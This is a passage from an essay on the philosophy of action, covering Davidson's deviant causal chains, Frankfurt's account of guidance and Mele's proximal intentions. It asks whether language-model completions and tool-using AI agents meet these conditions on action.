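# Guidance, feedback and proximal intentions as conditions on action, from human movement to AI agents

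## Why the right cause is not enough for action

The philosophy of action studies what separates the things people do from the things that merely happen to them. A woman who raises her arm to greet a friend is doing something. If a pulse from a magnetic coil held over her scalp makes the same arm rise, she is not, though an onlooker might see no difference. Wong uses this pair of cases in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025) to introduce what philosophers call the problem of action, and finds the same contrast in thinking, where a person can reason their way to a solution or have it come to them while their mind wanders.

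The most widely accepted answer is the causal theory of action, which holds that an event is an action when the agent's own beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. The woman's arm goes up because she wants to greet her friend and believes that raising it will do so, whereas the pulse lifts it regardless of what she wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes this as the standard theory and traces its most serious problem to the phrase "in the right way".

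### Davidson's theory and the climber

The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the theory its modern form in a 1963 paper, which opens his collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). He argued that someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude (such as a want, a sense of duty or a passing fancy) towards actions of a certain kind, and believes that this action is of that kind. Davidson called this pair the agent's primary reason and held that it causes the action.

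Acting for a reason requires that the reason cause the action, because a person can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. In Davidson's example, a cook wants a tastier stew and believes that sage would improve it, but he drops the sage in because something joggles his hand, not because of that want and belief.

Davidson also held that one event can be described in several ways. A man flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. He has done one thing, which is intentional under the description "flipping the switch" and unintentional under the description "alerting the prowler". For Davidson, an event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description.

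In 1973 Davidson published a case that meets the causal conditions but is not an intentional action. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. This want and this belief so unnerve him that his hold loosens. He never chose to let go, and he did not do it intentionally.

Set the story against the theory's conditions:

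1. The climber has a want: to be free of the weight and the danger.
2. He has a belief: loosening his hold would free him.
3. The two fit together. In their light, loosening his hold is a reasonable thing to do, so they make up a primary reason for doing exactly that.
4. His hold does loosen. What happens matches the description in his belief.
5. The want and the belief cause it. Without them he would have kept his nerve, and his grip.

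All five hold, yet nobody let go of the rope on purpose. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, in which a mental state causes what it represents but the agent does not do it intentionally.

Davidson considered and rejected a repair that requires the climber also to want to loosen his hold, and this second want to move his fingers. One can still ask how the first want and the belief produced the second want, and how the second want moved the hand. Either step could happen through nervousness. Keil makes the same point about intentions in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* The climber can form the intention to let go now, and only then lose control of his hands.

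In 1963, Davidson expected to be able to explain, without circularity, the right way for attitudes and beliefs to cause an action. The obvious explanation, that the right way is how causes operate when somebody acts intentionally, is circular because it assumes the notion the theory was meant to explain. By 1973 he despaired of spelling out the right way. His final formula, from a 1978 essay, was that attitudes and beliefs must cause the action "in the right way", and he called this account incomplete and unsatisfactory.

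Keil thinks Davidson was right to despair of specifying the right kind of causal chain. He argues that no physical property distinguishes deviant causal chains from normal ones, just as none distinguishes a medicine's side effects from its main effects. A side effect is just an effect that nobody wanted. If he is right, neurophysiologists could not find the deviance by examining the climber's nerves. Most defenders of the causal theory have been less resigned, and there have been many attempts to say what the climber's case lacks.

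### Where the chain goes wrong

In basic deviance, as in the climber's case, the causal chain goes wrong between the person's state of mind and the movement of his body. In consequential deviance, the movement comes about as it should, but the chain goes wrong between the movement and its result. In an example Davidson took from the philosopher Daniel Bennett, a man tries to kill someone by shooting at him. He misses widely, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. The gunman wanted the death and believed that firing would cause it, and it did, yet few people would say that he killed his victim intentionally.

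The gunman did pull the trigger, and he meant to. Keil uses Davidson's notion of descriptions to distinguish the two cases. The gunman's deed is intentional under the description "pulling the trigger", while the climber's loosening of his hold is intentional under no description. So the gunman acted, though he did not intentionally do what he set out to do, and the climber did not act at all. A philosopher who only wants to know which events are actions can therefore set aside the case of the pigs, but still has to explain why the climber's loosening is not an action.

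The philosopher David Armstrong suggested a more promising repair for the case of the pigs. On his view, the wanted effect must come about roughly along the route the agent had reasoned through, and the gunman's route, from trigger to bullet to wound to death, included no pigs. Davidson was unsure whether this would work, and Keil objects that events always stray a little from a plan, usually without making the deed any less intentional. Even if the repair worked, it would not solve the case of the climber. People do not plan the route by which an intention reaches their fingers, so the climber had no planned route to compare with what happened.

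Consequential deviance can occur inside the agent's body, so the skin does not separate the two kinds of deviance. Keil cites the philosopher Stoecker's case of a man who tries to cure his nausea by injecting himself with a drug that has no effect. He handles the needle so clumsily that the pain makes him vomit, and the vomiting cures him. The causal chain goes astray entirely inside his body, but he injected himself on purpose, so the deviance is consequential, as in the case of the pigs.

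Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, attributes the force of both stories to a lack of control. The climber loses his grip, and nobody can steer a herd of wild pigs. A man who lets go of a rope on purpose can stop halfway, or shake the rope free if it catches on his glove, but the unnerved climber's fingers open even if he would now prefer to hold on. Di Nucci takes this as a reason to give up the causal theory, because it defines action by what came before a movement rather than by control. But the examples don't require giving up the theory, as Di Nucci partly concedes. Our intuitions may demand control without the theory having to list it as a separate condition, if the right sort of cause already provides it.

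Three philosophers have tried to say what the missing control is. For Harry Frankfurt, it is guidance, the agent's readiness to correct a movement that goes off course while it is happening. For Alfred Mele, it comes from a proximal intention, an intention to do something now, which must start the movement and sustain it until it is complete. John Bishop requires that feedback, information about how the movement is going, return to the agent who is making it. Frankfurt offers guidance in place of a causal test, whereas Mele and Bishop keep the causal theory and try to complete it. A process that satisfies one of these conditions may not satisfy the others.

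### Loops, completions and tool calls

Engineers describe part of this with the terms "closed-loop" and "open-loop". LibreTexts' *Introduction*, a textbook chapter on control systems, defines a closed-loop system as one that uses measurements of its own output to adjust that output, whereas an open-loop system does not. A timer that runs a home's boiler from six until eight every morning is open-loop. If somebody leaves a window open, the boiler still stops at eight and the house stays cold. A thermostat is closed-loop because it measures the room's temperature and keeps the boiler on until the room reaches the chosen setting. It therefore makes up for the open window although it has no information about windows.

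Few people would say that a thermostat acts, so a closed feedback loop cannot be all there is to an agent's control. It may well be a part of that control, and we can check whether it is present.

The same question arises for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes a text and computes how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word or part of one. Software picks a token based on those probabilities, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end or the text reaches a set limit. A completion is the text a model produces in one such uninterrupted run.

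The model's text generation is clearly an open loop in one respect. While the model writes a computer program, it receives no information about whether the program would run, and while it writes a letter, it receives none about how the reader will take it. But each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the model's own output does return to it. Whether this counts as feedback in the sense that matters for action is open to dispute, and the answer may depend on which condition on action is meant.

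An AI agent, as the industry now usually uses the term, is a language model combined with software that lets it use tools. Developers supply descriptions of the available tools, such as a command line or a web browser. When the model's output includes a request to use a tool in the agreed format, known as a tool call, software outside the model executes it, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. This cycle, called the agent loop, repeats until the model produces an answer with no tool call. For example, if the model requests a file that does not exist, the software returns an error message, which becomes part of the model's input. The next output may well be a call to list the files that do exist. The model itself has not changed between the two outputs. In the usual design, each step passes information to the next only as text.

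The agent loop is closed in the engineer's sense, since information about the effects of one call can shape the next. How this maps on to the climber and the gunman is less clear. If writing a tool call corresponds to a bodily movement, the error message reports a consequence after the movement is over. If the behaviour being examined is the whole task, the same message arrives partway through, in time to correct the rest. An agent might therefore pass a test applied to the whole task but fail the same test applied to a single call.

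### Two questions about artificial systems

Wong distinguishes two problems that philosophers of action have seldom kept apart. The problem of action is whether a given stretch of behaviour is an exercise of the system's agency or something that merely happens to the system. The problem of agenthood is whether the system is an agent, that is, whether it can act at all.

Nobody doubts that healthy adults are agents. The climber is an agent whether or not his hand's movement was an action, so philosophers went straight to the problem of action. Agenthood is uncertain for infants, single-celled organisms and software, and Wong argues that it then has to be settled first, because if a system cannot act, none of its behaviour is action. The order is not completely strict, since Wong also grants that nobody can settle whether a system is an agent without some idea of which parts of its behaviour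 might count as actions.

Wong recommends combining two kinds of evidence when investigating agenthood. Researchers can study a system's internal organisation, but this may favour systems built like the agents they already know. They can also watch what the system does, but they may then see agents where there are none, since people readily see purposes even in simple shapes moving on a screen.

Frankfurt's, Mele's and Bishop's conditions are answers to the problem of action. Satisfying one of them would not settle whether an AI system is an agent, especially if the condition presupposes an intention. Whether artificial systems have intentions depends partly on what one thinks intentions are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that there is no obvious obstacle to saying they do if mental states can be ascribed wherever doing so successfully predicts behaviour. The question is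 harder if having an intention requires the right internal states, because it is far from obvious that artificial systems have them.

Evidence can help answer the narrower remaining question of whether AI agents that monitor and correct their tool use meet any of the three conditions, and whether a single completion fails them. The agent's loop is closed and the completion's is open, but this difference does not settle whether either one acts. The thermostat already shows that a closed loop is not enough for action, and none of the three conditions is simply that the loop be closed.

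This report applies the conditions to nine cases. Four come from the philosophy of action: a driver coasting downhill, a shaking hand and a glass, a patient whose body a neurophysiologist moves, and movement without feedback, as in dart throws, numb limbs and robot arms. The other five come from current AI: a model that plans a rhyme within a single completion, a model with a word inserted into its output, a coding agent that runs tests, an agent working on a long task, and models that mistook real computer systems for simulated ones.

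## The driver coasting downhill: Frankfurt's account of guidance

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt argued that whether a movement is an action depends on whether the person guides it while it is going on. He rejected the causal theorists' view that a movement is an action if the right mental states came before it and produced it.

### In touch with the movement

Suppose a woman wants to greet a friend, and this want sets her arm moving. On a theory that mentions only the want and its effect, the arm's rising would be her action even if she lost control of the arm the instant it began to rise. Frankfurt thought this could not be right. He wrote that a person who is acting is "necessarily in touch with the movements of his body" for as long as the action lasts, and that nobody can guide an event from an earlier moment.

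Frankfurt traced the problem of deviant causal chains to the same gap. The climber's desire and belief make him so nervous that his hand opens, but by then he has no control over his fingers. A theory cannot exclude such a case if everything it requires may be over by the time the movement happens.

Aguilar (2020), in *The Standard Story of Action and the Problem of Agential Guidance*, sets out a related argument of Frankfurt's about knowledge. If actions differed from mere movements only in their causes, a person could know she was waving only by working out what had made her arm go up. People don't seem to do this, but know they are waving because they are aware of what is happening at the time.

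The argument about timing counts against any theory on which the mental state stops acting as a cause once the movement starts. But a cause can keep acting, as when a man pushing a trolley causes it to move at every moment until he stops. Aguilar describes later causal theories, including Mele's, in which an intention comes slightly before the movement, then overlaps with it and sustains it until the agent reaches the goal. Frankfurt's argument therefore sets a requirement that causal theorists may be able to meet. He also needs his own account of what it is to be in touch with a movement.

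### Readiness to correct

Frankfurt's account starts from purposive behaviour, which he defined by two conditions. The behaviour must be subject to adjustments that compensate for interference, and whatever explains the interference must not also explain the adjustments.

A car in a high wind shows why Frankfurt needed both conditions. Suppose a gust pushes the car towards the verge, rebounds from a wall and pushes the car back into its lane. The same gust explains the swerve and the return, so nothing was keeping the car on the road. If the driver turns the wheel instead, the gust explains only the swerve. The car came back because of the driver, who would have turned the wheel just as readily if a pothole had caused the swerve. In Frankfurt's terms, an independent causal mechanism is then guiding the behaviour through its readiness to make corrections.

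Frankfurt's best-known example is a driver whose car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction, so he never intervenes. Frankfurt held that the car still moves under the driver's guidance, because the driver is prepared to intervene if necessary and is in a position to do so "more or less effectively".

Guidance therefore requires being ready and able to correct the car's movement, but not actually correcting it. Suppose two other drivers are coasting down the same hill. One is asleep, and the other is awake but his steering and brakes have failed. If the road is straight and empty, all three cars may roll down it in the same way. The sleeping driver isn't prepared to intervene and the driver with the broken controls can't, so neither is guiding his car. The guided car differs from the other two in what would happen if a dog ran into the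 road, and a record of the cars' actual movements wouldn't show that difference.

Frankfurt drew a parallel with bodily movement. Reaching for something is just as purposive when the mechanisms that would correct the arm never need to do so.

Di Nucci explains why guidance has to be a passive form of control. If guiding a movement were a further action, the theory would explain one action by another, and we would have to ask what made the guiding an action. This leaves the question of what it means to be able to make a correction that one never makes. He mentions the option of treating the ability as a disposition. Sugar is soluble even if it never gets wet, and a driver may likewise be able to brake throughout a journey on which he has no reason to.

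Some things people count as actions do not seem to fit Frankfurt's account. Aguilar makes an exception for ballistic actions, which the agent cannot correct once they have begun. Kelley goes further in *A Control Theory of Action*. He considers animals that act by "point-and-shoot", such as a frog catching a fly with its tongue, and concludes that Frankfurt's guidance is only one of several forms of control.

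### Whose guidance it is

Frankfurt wanted to explain what guided behaviour is and, separately, when the guidance belongs to the agent. The second problem arises because bodies are full of guided processes that nobody would call actions. When the light fades, for example, a person's pupils widen, which compensates for the dimness. The fading light and a mechanism in the eye and brain together explain the widening. Frankfurt attributed it to a local process in the person's body, so it isn't something the person does. A boiler controlled by a thermostat also seems to satisfy both clauses of his definition, though there is no agent for the guidance to belong to.

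Guidance can also come from outside the agent. The lecture notes for the course *Mind and Reality* point out that a web guides a spider's steps and a road guides a driver. If somebody straps you to an exercise bike and turns the wheels, the bike guides your legs.

Aguilar mentions a harder case, anarchic hand syndrome, in which a patient's hand can apparently guide complex movements that the patient doesn't own. This guidance comes from within the patient's body and is far more sophisticated than the control of a pupil's size, but the patient still isn't the one guiding the hand. So making the corrections more sophisticated doesn't make them the agent's own.

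It might seem natural to say that guidance belongs to the agent when it comes from the agent's intentions. Frankfurt rejected this because of spiders. A spider that walks across its web moves its own legs. If somebody picks it up and carries it across, the movement merely happens to it. *Mind and Reality* reconstructs his argument in five steps:

1. In the lives of spiders there is a contrast between acting and being moved.
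2. It is the same contrast as the one in human lives.
3. Spiders have no intentions and do not deliberate.
4. So intention cannot explain the contrast in spiders (from 1 and 3).
5. So intention cannot explain the contrast in humans (from 2 and 4).

The lecturer once told students that no amount of research would make a convincing case for intentions in spiders, but the published notes now have an "oops" beside the remark. The lecturer would rather attack the claim that the two contrasts are the same. Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a way to do this. It describes simple behaviour of this sort as action in a fairly weak sense, and says that much human action has a richer psychological structure, in which people pursue goals they have adopted after weighing their options. A causal theorist who accepts this distinction can keep intentions for the richer kind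 of action. But something else must then explain what the walking spider and the walking human have in common, which is roughly what Frankfurt was looking for.

It can also be unclear whose action something is, because more than one agent can be ready to intervene. In an example from Di Nucci, Ian shoots Jen while an invisible superhero stands by to steer the bullet if it strays. The shot is accurate and the superhero does nothing. By the standard Frankfurt applied to the driver, the superhero seems to have guided the bullet. Di Nucci is willing to accept that both may have killed Jen intentionally, since the superhero could easily have saved her.

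The same difficulty affects one of Frankfurt's own examples. In a 1969 paper on moral responsibility, he imagined that Black wants Jones to do something and will manipulate Jones's brain if Jones seems about to decide otherwise. Jones does it for his own reasons and Black never has to interfere, so Frankfurt held Jones exactly as responsible as if Black had not been there. Di Nucci argues in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt* that this example conflicts with the 1978 account of action. If Black did take over, Jones could not adjust or stop what his body was doing, so by the 1978 account Jones would not be acting. And even while Black does nothing, he can still intervene, so he seems to share in the action.

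This is hard to accept. Letting someone die when you could have saved her may be as bad as killing her, but it is not the same thing, and if Black stays idle, he has not done what Jones did. If readiness and ability make Black a participant, they are not sufficient for action. Kelley can avoid this by counting only changes in an individual's own mind or body as that individual's actions. Then neither the bullet's flight nor Jones's movement could be the bystander's action. But this restriction creates a problem for Frankfurt's example, because the car isn't part of the driver's body either. Whatever the driver is doing as he coasts would have to be a change in his own mind or body.

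### Does the driver need an intention to coast?

Alfred Mele objected in 1997 that Frankfurt's description of the driver, whom Mele calls Al, already contains what the causal theory needs. Frankfurt says that Al is satisfied with the car's speed and direction, but Al would have no basis for being satisfied if he had no desire or intention about how the car should move. Al lets the car coast because he wants or intends to, and we naturally hear that "because" as causal. Normally, if he had not wanted to coast, he would not have coasted. Mele asks why we should not say that Al's desire or intention is a cause of his coasting, and that purposive coasting requires some such cause.

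Di Nucci replies that Mele has not refuted Frankfurt's claim that guidance doesn't depend on a mental state causing the movement. To do that, Mele would have to show that guidance is impossible without such a cause, and he has shown only that we can plausibly suppose one. The word "because" doesn't settle the matter either. Di Nucci cites the philosopher Zhu, who notes that on some views a person's reasons explain what he does without causing it.

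The next, more specific reply is that Al may intend only to get home, and he leaves the car alone because coasting doesn't interfere with that. He does not intend *not* to coast, but it doesn't follow that he intends to coast. A causal theorist needs an actual mental state to serve as the cause, and having no objection to coasting is not such a state. The intention to get home can't serve as that cause on Davidson's theory, because the agent's reason has to concern the action under the description that makes it intentional, and an intention to get home is not about coasting.

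Di Nucci then adds an argument from Carolina Sartorio about omissions. A bystander sees a child drowning and fails to jump in. Sartorio argues that his failure is better explained by his not forming an intention to jump in than by his intending not to jump in. If the absence of an intention to jump in caused his failure, she argues, his intention not to jump in did not. Di Nucci applies this to Al, whose coasting we can regard as an omission to brake or steer. The car runs on without interference because Al has not formed an intention to interfere. Even if he intends to coast, that intention does not explain why the car runs on.

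These replies show that Al could guide the car without an intention to coast, but not that he could guide it without any goal. In Di Nucci's version Al still intends to get home, and that intention determines what would count as the car going wrong. If Al had neither that intention nor any other preference about the car, even for the road over the ditch, it would make no sense to call him prepared to intervene "if necessary", because nothing could make an intervention necessary. Mele was right that being satisfied presupposes some attitude towards how the car is moving. Di Nucci partly concedes this when he writes that an intervention would need, if anything, some intention to get home.

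Philosophers still disagree about what this attitude has to do. Mele takes it to cause the coasting. Frankfurt requires only that it would help to cause a correction if the car went astray, which may never happen on a straight and empty road. Sartorio's argument supports Frankfurt here, but only to the extent that the coasting is an omission. If Al let off the brake at the top of the hill to save petrol, his intention caused the car to start rolling in the ordinary way, and the omission came afterwards. Her argument also assumes that failing to form an intention can be a cause, so a philosopher who denies this has no reason to accept the argument. Kelley conjectures that when not doing something is an action, it consists at least partly of mental changes, such as a decision not to do it. On that view, Al would have to have decided to leave the car alone for his coasting to be an action, and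 a contented driver may never have thought about it.

### What does the guiding

Aguilar complains that Frankfurt is "notably vague" about how guidance comes about in the natural world. Aguilar argues that some mechanism must link an agent to the action she guides, and that without one it is a mystery how she guides anything. Frankfurt mentioned causal mechanisms that would correct a movement if necessary, but he did not say what they are or what makes some of them the agent's own. Aguilar also finds the causal theories incomplete, but he thinks Frankfurt and the other opponents of those theories are in a worse position.

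Di Nucci defends guidance and insists that it may well consist of causal mechanisms. He objects only to identifying an action's causes with particular beliefs, desires or intentions. In *Guidance of Visual Attention*, Buehler looks for such a mechanism in psychology.

Buehler starts with a macaque searching bushes for raspberries. The monkey guides its attention from one spot to the next. If a bright object suddenly appears at the edge of its view, the object captures its attention, and the monkey does not guide that shift. Buehler argues that the central executive system, which coordinates the mind's other capacities, controls the guided shifts but not the captured one. Psychologists credit this system with switching between tasks, keeping relevant memories active and suppressing distractions.

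On this account, the search begins when the executive system activates a picture-like memory of a berry. The system that directs visual attention then ranks the places in view by how closely their contents resemble the memory, and attention moves to the highest-ranked place. If there is no berry there, attention moves down the ranking until the monkey sees something that matches the memory well enough. When attention is captured, a separate system that responds to conspicuous things sets the ranking, whatever the monkey's aims.

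Buehler supports this with experiments that overload the executive system:

- Oh and Kim found that people searched a display more slowly when they also had to remember the locations of four squares.
- Lavie and colleagues had people generate random numbers or do sums while they searched, and their attention strayed to irrelevant items more often.
- Olivers and Eimer asked people to memorise a colour, which then influenced where they looked in a search. The influence doubled when people could not predict whether the search or the memory test would come next, and so had to pursue both goals at once.

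These results are good evidence that guided search draws on executive resources, but weaker evidence about ownership. On ownership, Buehler relies on a further argument that the executive system unifies the work of the animal's other systems in the service of the animal's goals, so what it controls is plausibly the work of the whole animal. The searchers in these studies were actively controlling their attention, whereas Frankfurt's driver only stands ready to intervene, and it is unclear how much executive control that takes. A commentator on the paper also worried that the proposal helps only if we understand the central executive better than we understand guidance, and perhaps we don't.

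Buehler does not offer executive control as a definition of guidance, and grants that nobody knows whether spiders have an executive system. The paper ends by conjecturing that every agent has some central structure that coordinates its parts, though not necessarily a psychological one. This leaves the mechanism of guidance in Frankfurt's spider unspecified. The mechanism Buehler proposes for primates is causal and operates while attention is moving, so it would be the kind Aguilar asks for and still respect Frankfurt's point about timing.

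### Disturbing the process

Guidance consists partly in what the agent would do if the process went off course, so watching a process run smoothly isn't enough to establish it. The natural test is to disturb the process and see whether the agent corrects it. Psychologists do this when they add a distracting item to a display. In work by Godijn and Theeuwes that Buehler cites, such items bent the path of people's attention, but people were still guiding it towards the target. While an AI agent works, testers can similarly alter a file it relies on.

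If a headwind slows the car and Al does nothing, he may be asleep or his accelerator may be broken, but he may also not mind getting home a little late. His inaction counts against his guidance only if the disturbance threatens something he wants, so the tester must already have some idea of what he wants. Aguilar observes that if a goal is described loosely enough to allow for adjustments along the way, the description no longer picks out the particular movement the agent is making, while an exact description leaves no room for adjustments. The headwind puts Al off course if his goal is to coast at fifty kilometres an hour, but not if his goal is to get home. Testers can partly avoid this problem by choosing a disturbance that would matter on any plausible description of the goal, such as a lorry across the road.

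A successful correction needs checking as well. Under Frankfurt's definition, it must not have the same explanation as the disturbance, so testers should try several kinds of disturbance, because a wind that happens to blow the car back into its lane will not do so after a pothole. They also need to know who or what made the correction, since it might have been somebody like Black or a local process like the one that widens the pupils. Buehler's emphasis on the individual's own goals suggests that testers can rule out a local process by changing the goal and repeating the disturbance. If Al decides to visit his sister instead of going home, he will start correcting towards her street, but his pupils will still widen in the dark.

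## The shaking hand and the glass: Mele's proximal intentions

In *Springs of Action* (1992), Alfred Mele describes a philosopher who intends to knock over a glass to distract a commentator. The intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes uncontrollably and knocks the glass over. In *The Contours of Control*, Shepherd attributes the deviance to the philosopher's lack of control, because he reaches his goal only by accident.

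The philosopher intends to do what his hand then does, like Davidson's climber in the version where he first forms the intention to let go. Adding an intention to the causes therefore doesn't rule out deviance. Mele also has to explain what an intention must do, once somebody has it, for the resulting movement to be an action. Frankfurt had left open what does the guiding when a person guides a movement, and Mele's answer is largely the intention.

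### Intentions for now and for later

Mele distinguishes distal intentions, which concern the future, from proximal intentions, which concern the present. In an example from *Folk psychology and proximal intentions* (Mele, Nadelhoffer and Khoudary, 2021), someone who intends to go to the pub tomorrow has a distal intention, while someone who intends to leave the office for the pub right now has a proximal one. An intention to continue doing something is also proximal, as when a person thinks about abandoning a film and then decides to watch the rest.

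The glass case is easy if the philosopher's intention is distal. Suppose he means to knock the glass over when the commentator stands up, but his hand starts to shake five minutes too early. A theory that requires a proximal intention excludes this case, because he doesn't intend to knock the glass over now. The case is harder if he intends to knock the glass over now and his hand shakes now.

Aguilar quotes Mele's list of the functions of intentions, which include initiating and sustaining intentional action, guiding and monitoring behaviour, helping people to coordinate what they do over time and with one another, prompting reasoning about what to do, and ending that reasoning. The first four apply to the glass. If the philosopher knocked it over in the ordinary way, his intention would set his arm moving (initiating) and keep it moving until the glass fell (sustaining). It would also direct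 his hand towards the glass with enough force to tip it (guiding), while he kept track of whether the hand was getting there (monitoring). Aguilar notes that Mele leaves some of the monitoring to separate perceptual mechanisms.

### Which job the philosopher's intention fails to do

The intention does cause the hand to move, so it might seem to have done the initiating at least. But Mele means something more specific by initiating than causing a movement to begin. Normally, when a person acquires a proximal intention, this sends signals to the appropriate muscles. Keil reports how Mele, in a book of 2003, used this idea to separate several versions of the climber's story, and they carry over to the glass:

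- The intention produces no signals to the muscles at all, and the nerves do everything.
- Signals set out but never reach the muscles. Instead they unnerve the man, and he quickly loses the intention.
- He keeps the intention, but his nervousness deprives him of control over his hands for a while.
- The signals reach the muscles and his fingers begin to move as he intended. This unnerves him, and nervousness takes over the rest of the movement.

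Mele holds that the climber does not perform the action of dropping his partner in any of these versions. The last version is the most informative because the intention initiates the movement normally and the movement goes wrong afterwards. A theory that classified movements only by how they began would count this one as an action, which is the weakness Frankfurt saw in causal theories.

We can test whether the intention does its other jobs by varying the story. If the philosopher changes his mind while his hand is shaking, the hand keeps shaking, so the intention was not sustaining the movement. If he had intended to knock over the water jug next to the glass, his hand would have shaken in the same way, so the intention was not guiding it either. He may well be monitoring the hand, since he can watch it, but what he sees does not affect how it moves.

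### Closing the gap

In most versions of the story, distress comes between the intention and the movement. Myles Brand proposed in 1984 to rule out such cases by requiring a mental event to cause an action immediately, with "no causal space" between the mental cause and the beginning of the bodily process. On his view, a movement caused through distress isn't an action.

Keil objects that this excludes too much. Ordinary actions can have a gap between the mental event and the movement, so Brand would have to say exactly what must not happen in the gap. John Bishop objects that the idea of an immediately preceding cause may make no more sense than the idea of two neighbouring points on a line, since there is always another point between them. There is also a version of the story in which the fingers begin to move as intended, with no gap, and nervousness interferes only later.

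A theory that closes the gap at the start therefore also needs a condition on the rest of the action. Irving Thalberg, drawing on Frankfurt's 1978 paper, argued in 1984 that an intention must sustain an action as well as set it off. Brand thought that several mechanisms provide guidance during an action, depending on how automatic the activity is and how predictable its later stages are.

To sustain a movement, an intention must do more than persist, since the philosopher can go on intending to knock over the glass while his hand shakes. The intention has to keep causing the movement, and Keil sees two problems with this. First, nothing in a gunman's mind can affect a bullet once it has left the gun, so an intention can sustain the pulling of the trigger but not the flight of the bullet. Second, if sustaining a movement just means keeping it under control, the theory uses the notion it was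 supposed to explain. Causal theorists need to describe sustaining as an ordinary causal process, and Bishop tried to do this with the engineering idea of a system that corrects itself by feedback.

### A plan inside the intention

Mele and Paul Moser published a full analysis of intentional action in 1994. It relies on Mele's view that the content of an intention is a plan. In the simplest case the plan represents only a basic action of some type, such as raising an arm. In other cases it also represents the route that the person means to take to the goal. Di Nucci reproduces the analysis, which in simplified form counts something that an agent does as intentional if and only if all of these conditions hold:

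1. What she does is an action.
2. She suitably follows a plan embedded in her intention, and the plan therefore suitably guides her.
3. Either the process by which she does it is close to the one that her evidence made probable, or she is exercising a suitably reliable skill in doing it that way.
4. The route she takes is a suitably reliable way of succeeding in her circumstances, and its reliability depends in an appropriate way on her own reliable control over whether she succeeds.

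The gunman whose stray shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs fails most of the conditions on this list. He planned on a bullet wound, his evidence did not suggest pigs, he has no skill in killing by stampede, and shooting wide is not a reliable way to kill anybody. The analysis is less useful in the philosopher's case. It excludes him because his shaking is not an action, but we wanted the theory to explain why it is not. The requirement that a plan guide him would explain this if we knew what guiding was. The word "suitably" occurs five times in the wording that Di Nucci quotes, and it sounds much like Davidson's "in the right way".

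Di Nucci mainly objects to the appeal to the gunman's plan. If we reply to the case of the pigs by saying that the gunman really intended to kill his victim by hitting her in the chest, we change his intention, and so change the example instead of answering it.

Changing the example doesn't help for long, because a new deviant case will fit the new intention. Suppose the gunman says he meant the bullet to hit her in the chest. It might hit her there but be stopped by a bulletproof vest, and the impact might knock her onto a knife that kills her. If he then says he meant the bullet itself to kill her, we can construct another accident that fits that intention too. The regress ends only when the plan is too detailed for anyone to have had it.

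Di Nucci thinks Mele and Moser's plans are too elaborate for real agents. Any act has indefinitely many fine-grained descriptions, and nobody represents them all. People do many things out of habit without representing a goal. They also often don't mind how they reach a goal, so including the means in the intention may misdescribe what they want.

A plan can be fulfilled in every detail without the agent being in control. In another version of Di Nucci's story about Ian and Jen, the bullet takes exactly the path Ian planned, but only because the invisible superhero catches it halfway and steers it there. Di Nucci concludes that Ian did not kill Jen. This version counts against any theory that only compares what happened with what the agent planned. It counts less clearly against Mele and Moser, because their last condition requires the agent to have reliable control, which Ian lacked. Di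 Nucci would reply that anyone who needs a condition about control has conceded his point.

### Does the regress reach the sustaining condition?

Di Nucci presents his argument as an objection to the whole strategy of appealing to guiding and sustaining, and says that it applies to the climber too. But the regress doesn't undermine the sustaining condition, because it depends on what a plan leaves out, and sustaining is a requirement on how the intention and the movement are connected during the movement, not a further detail in the plan. Even if the philosopher's intention were as simple as "knock over that glass", his hand would still go on shaking if he gave the intention up. Di Nucci grants in a footnote that his point is directed only against making the content of the intention more specific, and that there may be other strategies.

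Requiring the intention to sustain the movement has its own problem, however. Suppose the philosopher is upset only for as long as he intends to knock over the glass. If he abandoned the plan, he would calm down at once and his hand would stop shaking. His intention then sustains the shaking from beginning to end, but his hand still knocks the glass over by accident. So deviance can also occur in how an intention sustains a movement.

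This philosopher's hand does not respond to *what* he intends. It stops shaking if he gives up his intention, but it would have shaken in the same way if he had intended to spill the jug. Markus Schlosser (2007), whose proposal Di Nucci discusses, locates the fault here, arguing that an action's mental cause must produce it in virtue of its content and that nervousness has no content to pass on. Di Nucci objects that Schlosser merely stipulates this. But one can compare what the hand does under two different intentions without first deciding whether nervousness has content. Sustaining is not enough without sensitivity to what is intended, which is why Bishop included both in his account of control.

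Torbjörn Tännsjö raised a difficulty for any such appeal to content. When someone kicks a ball, her legs make many movements that aren't part of the content of her wish to kick it. If an action must match the content of an intention, it is unclear what to say about those movements. Causal theorists can say that she kicks the ball intentionally without intentionally lifting her foot twelve centimetres, but they then need to explain what controls the height of her foot.

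### Reaching for a cup: Pacherie's three levels

Pacherie (2008), in *The phenomenology of action*, argues that there are three kinds of intention, each of which helps to control the action until it ends. Distal intentions are formed in advance, proximal intentions are intentions to act now, and motor intentions involve the representations that the brain uses to set the details of a movement. Earlier theorists had distinguished only the first two, and they tended to assume that the distal intention plays no further role once the proximal one is in place.

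Suppose a woman decides in the morning to have tea with her neighbour at four o'clock. Her distal intention settles what she will do but leaves nearly everything else open, including which cup she will drink from and where it will be. At four she sits down, sees a cup to the left of the teapot and intends to pick it up now. To form this proximal intention, she has to combine her plan with what she sees and what she remembers about the movements she can make. Her motor intention then fixes the path of her arm and the shape of her grip. Pacherie observes that people grip the same cup differently depending on whether they want to drink from it or turn it upside down.

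Each level has its own kind of control. At the distal level, people check what they are doing against their reasons, values and other plans, as the woman does if she remembers that she has promised to give up caffeine. At the proximal level, if she sees that the cup is full to the brim, she lifts it slowly to spare the tablecloth. The motor level works faster than conscious perception, so if somebody nudges the saucer as she reaches, her hand may change course before she notices anything.

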